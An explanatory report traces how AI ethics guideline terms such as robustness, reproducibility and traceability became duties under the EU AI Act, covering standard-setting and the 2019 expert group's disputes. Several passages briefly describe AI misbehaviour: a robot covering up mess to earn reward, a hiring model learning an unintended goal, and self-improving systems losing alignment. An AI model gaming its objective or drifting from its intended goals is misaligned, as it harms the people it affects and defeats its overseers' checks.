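# How reproducibility, robustness, traceability and logging moved from AI ethics guidelines into EU law

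## How a word in a guideline becomes a duty in EU law

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for others and leaves most alone. Much of its vocabulary is older than the law. Robustness, reproducibility and traceability were already common terms in AI ethics guidelines of the late 2010s, including the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group working for the European Commission (the EU's executive) published in April 2019. A company could ignore those Guidelines without breaking any law. The legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly stayed with non-binding guidelines, while the EU opted for binding rules.

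Several steps separate a guideline from a fine: a legislative proposal, a regulation, a request to private standards bodies, a draft standard, a public enquiry, an official review and an assessment of the product. The people who settle what a word means change along the way. Article 15 of the Act, which requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, illustrates this process. Robustness is how far a system keeps performing as it should when inputs, surroundings or components change or fail.

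### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

If an employer uses software to sort job applications, the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The employer is the deployer because it uses the software professionally. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider.

The software company may well have built its CV sorter on a large language model from a third company. The Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, and SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* reproduces both definitions. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can integrate it into their own systems. In this example,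 the language model is the general-purpose AI model and the CV sorter is the AI system.

The rules for AI systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. Nine practices, such as social scoring, pose an unacceptable risk and are banned. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A third group, which includes chatbots, has transparency duties, and all other systems have no specific obligations.

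The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system serves a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating creditworthiness or identifying people remotely by their faces. The second is when the system is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside check. A provider whose system serves a listed use can avoid the high-risk requirements by documenting an assessment that the system poses no significant risk, but must still register it. In 2026 legislators narrowed the second case by moving machinery out of the Act's direct scope. Machinery is to get equivalent requirements under its own sectoral law.

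The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It regulates them by their capabilities rather than their uses, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). So one CV sorter can involve two sets of duties, the model maker's for the language model and the software company's for the finished tool.

### Who decides what "appropriate" means

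The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, reworked the text and reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online's chronology, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it was signed on 13 June. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The article sets no numerical threshold and no test, but it requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks for measurement.

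The vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985, EU product law has followed the New Approach, in which the law sets only broad, binding objectives, called "essential requirements", and technical standards supply the detail. Lawmakers then don't have to amend the law whenever testing methods improve. The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, explains that the AI Act follows this approach. Someone other than the lawmakers therefore has to define "appropriate".

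Officials at the Commission, who order the standards, have the next chance to clarify the legislators' wording. The order in force is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced one from May 2023. It covers ten areas, including robustness. For accuracy, the officials added a definition (the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed) and an instruction that providers declare and validate their metrics. For robustness, they wrote two sentences that require only that the standard cover everything in Article 15(4), which leaves the legislators' wording as vague as it was.

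The same document does set some limits. Standards must reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice. This need not include research still at an experimental stage. Risks are considered in light of a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies.

The addressees are CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, without a vote. When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, participating countries had twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and comment on the quality management draft, and partner organisations such as the European Trade Union Confederation could also comment.

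The drafters of the standard are the first who have to decide what "appropriate" means in practice. For the CV sorter, they might specify tests with misspelt job titles and badly scanned pages, and a limit on how far these errors may move an applicant's rank. The Commission's request permits specifications of process or method as well as of technology, so the standard could instead set out how the provider should choose and justify its own limit.

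Whether private bodies should make such choices is disputed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025 and noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights, beyond the technical ones. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet, 2024) goes further and argues that no standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and need a judge. The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content so long as the standard follows the procedures and fits the law. The Ombudsman's description seems more accurate for robustness. Neither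 the Act nor the request specifies how much a ranking may vary before it becomes unfair to an applicant, and that is hardly a technical question.

The Commission can veto a finished standard. It reviews each one against a checklist that includes whether the requirements leave room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard has no legal effect until the reference is published. The Commission considers it part of EU law from then on, based on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, *James Elliott* (2016) and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Parliament and member states can formally object after publication.

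Once a standard is cited, a provider who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that its system meets the requirement. This applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirement, according to *Article 40* of the Act, as republished by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Article 15(4) also deals with systems that keep learning after sale and may use their own biased outputs as input. A robustness standard that did not cover that point would give no presumption about it.

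Before selling a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For most listed uses, including CV sorting, this is an internal check. No outside body takes part, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The company that built the CV sorter therefore judges whether its own product is robust enough, and the first outsider to examine it may be a national market surveillance authority, after the product is in use.

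If that authority disagrees, the provider risks a fine. Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the supervisor is usually the Commission's own AI Office. Under the amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, the AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. Companies can go to court, so judges make the final decision on what "appropriate" meant.

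### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

Applying a harmonised standard "remains voluntary", according to a Commission page copied on Longterm Wiki. A provider may demonstrate compliance in another way.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that when a company follows a cited standard, the burden of proof shifts to the public authorities, who must show that the product does not conform. Without a cited standard, the software company has to work out for itself what level of robustness is appropriate for a CV sorter and write down why, and a regulator may later disagree.

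For some providers, the choice also determines who checks their products. A company selling remote biometric identification may do its own assessment if it has applied the harmonised standards in full. If it has applied them only in part, or if they do not exist, it must bring in a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. Some sector laws let manufacturers of regulated products skip the outside assessor if they follow the sector's standards. These manufacturers keep that option only if they have also applied standards covering all the AI requirements.

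In both cases, "common specifications" can serve the same purpose as standards. The European Commission may write these rules itself when standardisation fails, under the power set out on its *Article 41* page. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power at that stage.

The incentive to follow a standard is stronger in some cases than in others. The maker of the CV sorter assesses itself with or without a standard, so it would lose only legal certainty without one. That may still be a serious loss for a small firm with no legal department.

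### Enacted, but not yet applicable

The Act applies in stages. Its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

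According to the amending law's preamble, the reasons were that both the standards and the national authorities were late. CEN and CENELEC had missed a deadline of April 2025. The request of June 2025 gave them about ten weeks, until the end of August, and they missed that deadline too. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced exceptional measures to speed up the work, but these did not produce the full set of standards in time. By October 2026, only one standard was out, on quality management, and the robustness standard was still in development.

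So the requirements for high-risk systems have been enacted, but providers don't have to comply with them yet. In December 2026, for example, no authority can fine anyone under Article 15 for a CV-sorting system that isn't robust.

Many systems will also remain exempt after the requirements start to apply. A system already on the market by then has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold in time, later copies of the same type and model are exempt too. A CV-sorting system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be lawfully sold for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

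### Reliability, goals and correction

Now suppose the software company trained its sorter on ten years of an employer's hiring decisions. The employer wants the applicants who would do the job best. Judging whether the tool is any good means answering three separate questions.

Engineering quality means that the system works reliably. The sorter does well here if it gives the same applicant the same score on different days, can process a scanned page, and leaves a usable record when it crashes.

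A model's goals are the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about after training, which can differ from what its makers wanted. The term does not imply that the software has wishes or awareness. Training rewarded this model for matching past hiring decisions, so it may have learned to favour people who resemble those the employer hired before, even in their hobbies and turns of phrase. Better engineering would not fix this, because a more reliable model would pick the wrong people more consistently.

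*Can people notice and correct it?* Oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop a system. A recruiter who sees only the top twenty of four hundred applicants can overrule any ranking on her screen, but she won't see a good candidate ranked 250th. If she did find that candidate, she could interview them, but she would still need the provider to change what the model had learned.

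The answers to these questions can be good or bad in any combination. A CV sorter with the right aim may still fail every time someone uploads a photograph, and one with the wrong aim may do little harm if a recruiter regularly reads a sample of the rejected CVs.

The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency. Most of these concern engineering quality, though transparency also helps oversight. Bias would cover the sorter's learned preference where it tracks sex or ethnic origin. But a steady preference for applicants who row and who write in short sentences is predictable, and it might not count as bias in the legal sense. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", which could cover an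 aim that nobody wrote down, but the requirements are judged against the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in writing.

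## The 2019 Guidelines and what was cut from the draft

AI safety researchers used "robustness" as a technical term well before EU lawmakers did, and for them it was only one part of making a system safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five kinds of accident, using an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its objective only mentioned dirt. If it earned rewards for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. It might do poor work if its trainers could only check on it now and then. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting. And a robot trained in offices might keep its office habits in a factory, where they are dangerous. Only the factory problem has "robustness" in its name, which is "robustness to distributional shift". Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system trained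 on and those it meets later.

*Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Ortega, Maini and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made clearer distinctions by dividing safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification is about whether a system does what its operators actually want. Robustness is about whether it stays within safe limits when something disturbs it, such as an unfamiliar setting or an attacker. Assurance is about whether people can monitor and control it while it runs. The CV sorter that learned to favour rowers has a specification problem, so making it more robust would not fix it.

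Principles written for a wider public used the word "robustness" more loosely. In January 2017, participants at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI. They include a list of research questions, one of which is how to make systems so robust that "they do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked". That covers both specification and robustness in DeepMind's sense. Separate principles called for highly autonomous systems whose goals align with human values, and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves.

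The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Its robustness principle says that systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. It does not address a system's goals. In May 2024 the member countries added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". DeepMind's researchers would have called that assurance. The member countries also moved traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system was built and what it did, from the robustness principle to the accountability principle.

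Overlapping membership helps explain why the OECD's 2019 text resembles the EU's Guidelines, which came out a month earlier. Several of the EU's experts also sat on the OECD's expert group, as did the Commission (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

### Fifty-two experts and a consensus rule

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and wanted ethics guidelines within nine months. One of the 52 members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides dated 19 March, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta included lobby associations and counted 26 industry members, half the group. By their count, the software company SAP was represented three times,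 through its own AI expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Counting members by employer misses their other affiliations. The membership list gives Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, but he also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival. According to CSER, two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also advised the group. So people worried about the long-term dangers of AI had access to the drafting, and at least one of them was a member.

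The rules required the group to seek consensus. Smuha, who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, writes that any member could refuse to sign and publish a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, so Metzinger signed a text that he attacked in the press when it came out a few weeks later. However, a note on its first page says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

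### From ten requirements to seven

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December 2018. Consultation on the draft closed on 1 February 2019 and drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's page *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final text followed on 8 April.

The draft started from five ethical principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair and operate transparently. The group took them from AI4People, a project that had condensed several earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's. AI4People did not keep Asilomar's call for aligned goals as a separate principle. The final Guidelines kept four of the five principles and dropped "do good", which Smuha lists among the most controversial points in the group's discussions.

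From the principles the group derived requirements, ten in December and seven in April. Most of the change was merging:

| December 2018 draft | April 2019 Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
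| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The draft listed safety as a separate requirement, which the group defined as ensuring that a system "will indeed do what it is supposed to do" without harming people, resources or the environment. Robustness was another requirement, with four parts: resilience to attack, a fall-back plan, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. The April text kept these four parts but no longer listed safety separately, adding it instead to the second part, now called "fallback plan and general safety".

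The definition barely changed, but the April text added that the safety measures a system needs depend on the size of the risk, which depends on the system's capabilities. It also added that developers should prepare and test safety measures in advance where they can foresee particularly high risks, from the system or even from its development. It dropped a sentence calling for formal mechanisms "to measure and guide the adaptability of AI systems."

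The group also brought its description of robustness closer to safety research between December and April. In the draft, robustness mostly meant coping with "errors or inconsistencies" over a system's life. In April it meant that a system should reliably behave as intended, even when its surroundings change or when people or other artificial agents work against it. The cleaning robot in the factory is an example of changed surroundings. The group therefore added safety ideas between the two versions as well as removing some.

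Traceability also became more prominent. The draft treated it mainly as a technical method, paired with auditability, and as an item in the assessment list. The group acknowledged that traceability cannot always show why a system reached a decision, but said it can show "how it came about". The April Guidelines made traceability a named part of the transparency requirement, alongside explainability and communication, and applied it to data sets and labelling as well as decisions. They kept reproducibility under robustness but defined it more narrowly, as whether an experiment gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions.

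The section on "Governance of AI Autonomy" changed more. In December the High-Level Expert Group wrote that more autonomous systems need more extensive testing and stricter governance. In April it wrote instead that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing it needs. In practice the two rules often lead to the same result. But the final Guidelines have no counterpart to the draft's next sentence, in which the group required AI systems to keep working as intended "when feedback signals become sparser".

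Feedback signals tell a learning system how well it is doing. Suppose a recruiter corrects the CV sorter's rankings every day for the first month, then checks them only once a quarter. After that first month, the sorter can drift for weeks before anyone notices, so its developer would have to find out in advance whether it still ranks people sensibly during the long gaps. The group gave no source for the sentence, but the difficulty is the same as with the cleaning robot whose trainers can only check on it occasionally. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called this "scalable oversight" and listed it separately from robustness.

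The sentence was vague and came with no test, and nobody outside machine learning would have known how to apply it. Still, it was the most direct statement in the draft's requirements about how a system behaves when people are not checking it. It also applied to ordinary products of 2018, unlike the draft's better-known warning about the future.

### The passage on longer-term concerns

That warning was in section 5.5, "Potential longer-term concerns", the last of five "critical concerns". The other four were identification without consent, covert AI systems, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. The High-Level Expert Group stated that it had not agreed on the list as a whole. In a separate notice on section 5.5, it wrote that the sub-section had proven "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for views.

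The members who wrote the section made a standard argument about unlikely disasters. They conceded that the scenarios were speculative and might be very unlikely, but the harm could be very high, so it made sense to keep considering them and to spend money on reducing the uncertainty. They gave three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. AGI is AI that can handle any intellectual task a human can.

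The group added a footnote to each example. In the one on consciousness, it warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers. In the one on moral agents, meaning systems that form moral judgements and act on them, it warned that people might lose responsibility for what such systems did. Footnote 20, on self-improving AGI, is the only place in the draft where the group discussed a system losing the goals its makers had given it.

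The footnote describes a system whose designers carefully give it human values. The system then develops a more powerful successor, which develops another, but the designers worked only on the first. Because "goal-permanence and value alignment would not be assured" from one generation to the next, later systems might "lose alignment with human values" even if nobody made a mistake at the start. The group said explicitly that this did not apply to the systems of the time, or to systems that merely improve their internal models as they gather experience.

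That last exclusion makes the footnote narrower than it looks. Footnote 20 covers only systems whose designers succeeded in giving them the right values. It leaves out the more common problem that training may not instill those values in the first place. The CV sorter, for example, learned its wrong goal in training, without any self-improvement.

The final Guidelines kept a short passage on long-term risks under the same title, although Klöver and Fanta report that the section "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote. The passage keeps the argument that uncertain, high-impact developments deserve attention, but a call for regular assessments replaced the call to invest in reducing uncertainty. The whole list of critical concerns moved from the chapter on ethical principles to a closing section, where it follows a list of AI's opportunities. AGI and the other examples went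 into a single footnote, with the comment that some consider them possible long-term concerns and many others find them unrealistic. The final text omits the explanation of how a system might lose its values.

The April text still uses the word "alignment". In a passage that Smuha quotes, it says that trustworthy systems should be ethical, "ensuring alignment with ethical norms". A company can satisfy that by checking its product against a list of principles, without asking what goals a trained model has picked up.

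The evidence suggests that members other than the companies were responsible for the cut. According to Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Theirs is the only report of these threats, so it deserves some caution, but it is consistent with Smuha's account. She writes that members debated AGI and artificial moral agents until "the last hour of the last meeting" before adoption, and that the dividing lines on this subject often did not follow the stakeholder groups. Most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether these particular concerns were risks or science fiction. The public consultation produced the same split.

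### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger's complaint went well beyond section 5.5. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject. He used "ethics washing" to mean industry organising ethical debates to buy time, distract the public and prevent or delay real regulation. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final version, agreed with him in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

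The main dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. They ran workshops and came up with several, including autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides that it is AI. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, named the head of Digitaleurope, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, as a driving force. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

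The draft published in December already uses the term "critical concerns" and does not contain the words "red lines", so the term was gone before the public consultation began. Metzinger's claim that the final document has no non-negotiable principles left is too strong. As Smuha points out, the Guidelines say that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. They also say that a system should not be developed or used in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But they do not list applications that nobody may build, which is a real loss because a company can nearly always persuade itself that its product respects human dignity.

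Metzinger also objected to the title. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The group had heard this objection during the consultation and added a paragraph explaining that trustworthiness covers the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself.

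Other members were happier with the result. Renda (2019), in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, called the Guidelines an "extremely ambitious document" and stressed that ethical principles would be tested in practice on a large scale for the first time. Smuha gave the fullest reply to the charge of ethics washing. She argued that expert groups have no power to make law and that the Commission had asked this one for voluntary guidelines, so critics who wanted binding rules were directing their complaints to the wrong body. Many existing EU laws already applied to AI, and the Guidelines state that they are no substitute for present or future regulation.

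Smuha's best evidence is the group's second report, from June 2019, which recommended that the EU consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. A group set up to ward off regulation is unlikely to have recommended this. However, Smuha had coordinated the process she was defending, and Klöver and Fanta report that work on the second report had stopped in November 2018 so that the Guidelines could be ready in time. In this small case, ethics delayed law by some months.

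Some of what Metzinger saw as sabotage may have been due to haste. He complained, in a passage Haggstrom quotes, that the case studies had been destroyed. The draft had promised four, on healthcare, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. According to Smuha, the group could not test its assessment list on real cases before the deadline, so it proposed a pilot afterwards instead.

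### From a checklist to a bill

The assessment list, a set of questions for companies to ask about their own systems, was the most practical part of the Guidelines. According to the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the list's pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with an open survey, in-depth interviews and a forum for comments. The group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020.

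ALTAI includes some material that had been cut from the Guidelines. For systems that continue to learn while in use, it asks whether the developer has considered that the system may find new and unusual ways to score well on its objective, such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess instead of removing it. Under the heading of traceability, ALTAI also asks about logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs. But ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment, so a company faces no consequences for answering "no" to every question.

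By then the Commission had already decided roughly what it wanted to make compulsory. Its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised in 2019 to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, which set out options for a law. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses in six areas: training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and special rules for remote biometric identification. The robustness requirements still included reproducible outcomes.

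The White Paper also explains part of the selection. More than 350 organisations had tried the assessment list, and the main lesson the Commission drew from their feedback was that existing law already covered several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors nothing specific covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. Gaps in the law therefore counted for more than ethical importance. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, two members of the group, found the White Paper disappointing. Their article, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, raised the question of whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf.

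The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the accompanying memorandum, it described the requirements for high-risk systems as the result of two years' preparation, "derived from the Ethics Guidelines" and already state of the art for many diligent companies. The headings support the claim that the requirements came from the Guidelines. The claim about existing practice helps explain which requirements could make it into the law. Hardly anyone in 2021 knew how to show that a trained model had acquired the right goal, so the requirements that careful companies already met probably concerned more familiar tasks, such as testing, documentation and record-keeping.

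Here is what happened to the seven requirements in the proposal:

| April 2019 requirement | In the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight became Article 14. Agency got no article of its own, though Article 5 banned some manipulative systems. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15 covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 9 risk management. Reproducibility was not in Article 15. |
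| Privacy and data governance | Data governance became Article 10. Privacy stayed with existing data protection law. |
| Transparency | Article 13 covered information for users, Article 12 logs and Article 11 documentation. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own. Article 10 required providers to examine their data for bias. |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No binding article. Companies could include environmental goals in voluntary codes of conduct under Article 69. |
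| Accountability | No single article. Parts of it went into quality management and conformity assessment, but people harmed by a system got no new right to redress. |

Four of the seven requirements became articles, at least in part, under recognisable names. The other three remained as fragments or voluntary commitments.

Three of the draft's five critical concerns, all subjects on which Metzinger had wanted red lines, reappeared in the proposal two years after the Guidelines. It banned social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. It also required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. If industry had hoped that voluntary ethics would keep binding rules from being proposed, it had failed. The proposal did not cover autonomous weapons because it excluded military systems. Nor did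 it address the longer-term concerns, and alignment entered the Act only in 2024, with the rules on general-purpose models.

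## Reproducibility: from a property of systems to a property of tests

In the 2019 Guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group asked for AI experiments to be reproducible, meaning that they show "the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions", so that scientists and policymakers could describe accurately what AI systems do. It suggested replication files, packages of material that let others rerun a test. In the same passage, the group wrote that the results of AI systems should be reproducible. It therefore applied the requirement to systems but defined reproducibility in terms of experiments, and one can be reproducible without the other.

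Researchers don't fully agree on what "reproducibility" means either. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) defines it broadly as the possibility of repeating the same or a similar experiment and getting the same or similar results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, bases its definition more on who repeats the experiment. In the ACM definitions that Kowald presents in lecture slides, a result is repeatable if the original team can get it again, reproducible if a different team can get it with the same setup, and replicable if a different team can get it with a different setup.

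For the CV sorter, the neighbouring terms come to this:

| Term | What it means for the CV sorter |
|---|---|
| Determinism | The same CV always gets exactly the same score. |
| Repeatability | The software company reruns its own test and gets the same result. |
| Reproducibility | Another team runs the company's test and gets the same result. |
| Reliability | The sorter also works on CVs unlike any it has seen before. |

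A sorter that gives every scanned CV a score of zero is deterministic but unreliable, while one whose scores for the same CV vary by a tenth of a point may be reliable enough. The 2019 definition does not specify who repeats the experiment, so it covers both repeatability and reproducibility in the ACM's sense.

### How the word dropped out of the law

The High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG) had set a stricter standard in its draft of December 2018, under which independent evaluators should be able to confirm and reproduce the accuracy of a system's results. It admitted that this was difficult because many AI systems are complex, opaque and non-deterministic, and small differences in training can change the outcome. It also warned that a lack of reproducibility could lead to unintended discrimination. Its draft questions for developers included what makes a system's decisions vary under the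 same conditions, and whether this variation affects anyone's fundamental rights.

That worry is sensible. Suppose an applicant's CV scores just above the cut-off on Monday but would have scored just below it on Tuesday with nothing changed. Nobody has discriminated against this applicant in the usual sense, but the decision is arbitrary. The group left the link to discrimination out of its April definition but kept a question about variable decisions in its assessment list.

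The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 turned reproducibility into a proposed legal duty. Under robustness and accuracy, it listed four things a law might require of AI systems: that they be accurate, or at least correctly reflect how accurate they are; that their outcomes be reproducible; that they cope with errors and inconsistencies; and that they resist attacks and manipulation. It did not explain how close two outcomes had to be to count as reproduced, or who should be able to reproduce them. In its *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, CSER asked the Commission to specify "reproducible outcomes" further and provide clear benchmarks.

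The expert group's final *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, published in July 2020, did little to answer this. Its glossary defines reproducibility as the "closeness" of the results of two actions that have the same input and follow the same documented method. This makes reproducibility a matter of degree, which is more realistic than demanding the same behaviour, but the group did not say how close the results must be. It asked developers to consider whether poor reproducibility could cause damage, test which conditions affect reproducibility, and document how they verify it.

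The same questions in ALTAI also cover whether developers monitor if a system is "meeting the intended goals". In a footnote, the group cautioned that performance metrics are only an abstraction of what a system actually does. So in 2020, ALTAI still had one heading for checking that a system gives stable results and checking that it does what its makers intended.

Article 15 of the Commission's April 2021 proposal took up three of the White Paper's four elements and left out the fourth, reproducible outcomes. It would have required providers to declare accuracy levels and systems to be resilient to errors and attacks. Parliament and the Council did not restore reproducible outcomes to the high-risk requirements. The word "reproducibility" does not appear in Articles 8 to 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or in Annex IV, which lists the technical documents a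 provider must prepare. The preamble summarises the seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines, but it describes technical robustness only as coping with problems, resisting manipulation and minimising unintended harm.

The most likely reason is that the duty would have been hard to write. A strict version would have ruled out many useful systems, and a loose one would have needed the benchmarks that CSER had asked for, which did not exist.

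### What the Act requires instead

Article 15(1) comes closest to replacing reproducibility, by requiring that systems "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". "Those respects" are accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the level of performance must stay steady, though individual results may change.

Suppose the CV sorter decides which of 400 applicants to shortlist, and the company runs it twice on the same CVs. It gets 40 decisions wrong each time, so its accuracy is 90% in both runs. If it makes its mistakes on the same 40 people, the runs agree completely. But if it makes them on a different 40 people in the second run, 80 applicants, a fifth of the total, get opposite answers in the two runs, and comparing the accuracy figures would not reveal this.

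Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that the legislators defined neither consistent performance nor the lifecycle over which it must last. Until a standard or a court settles the question, a provider whose system's accuracy falls from 91% in January to 88% in June has to decide whether that is consistent.

Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The employer can compare these figures with those of other products, but the provision does not require providers to state how much the results vary between repeated tests. A company that tests its sorter five times and gets results between 86% and 91% may be tempted to report only the highest.

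Under Article 9, which covers risk management, providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. A provider could use such a threshold to limit variation, for example by requiring that a CV's rank move by no more than five places in 95% of repeated runs. This would be a good way to write a reproducibility requirement for a system with some randomness. But the provider chooses the threshold, and can pick one that has nothing to do with repeated runs.

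Annex IV requires the provider's file to describe the test procedures, test data and metrics, and to include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The signatures identify who is responsible for a result, but they don't show that anyone else would get it. The file must also cover software versions and the computing resources used. An engineer could rebuild much of a test from this file, but the provider does not have to supply anything like the replication files of 2019, which were meant to let someone else run the test. The file is also not public. A regulator can obtain it, along with the test data and in some circumstances the source code, but a rejected applicant or a university researcher cannot.

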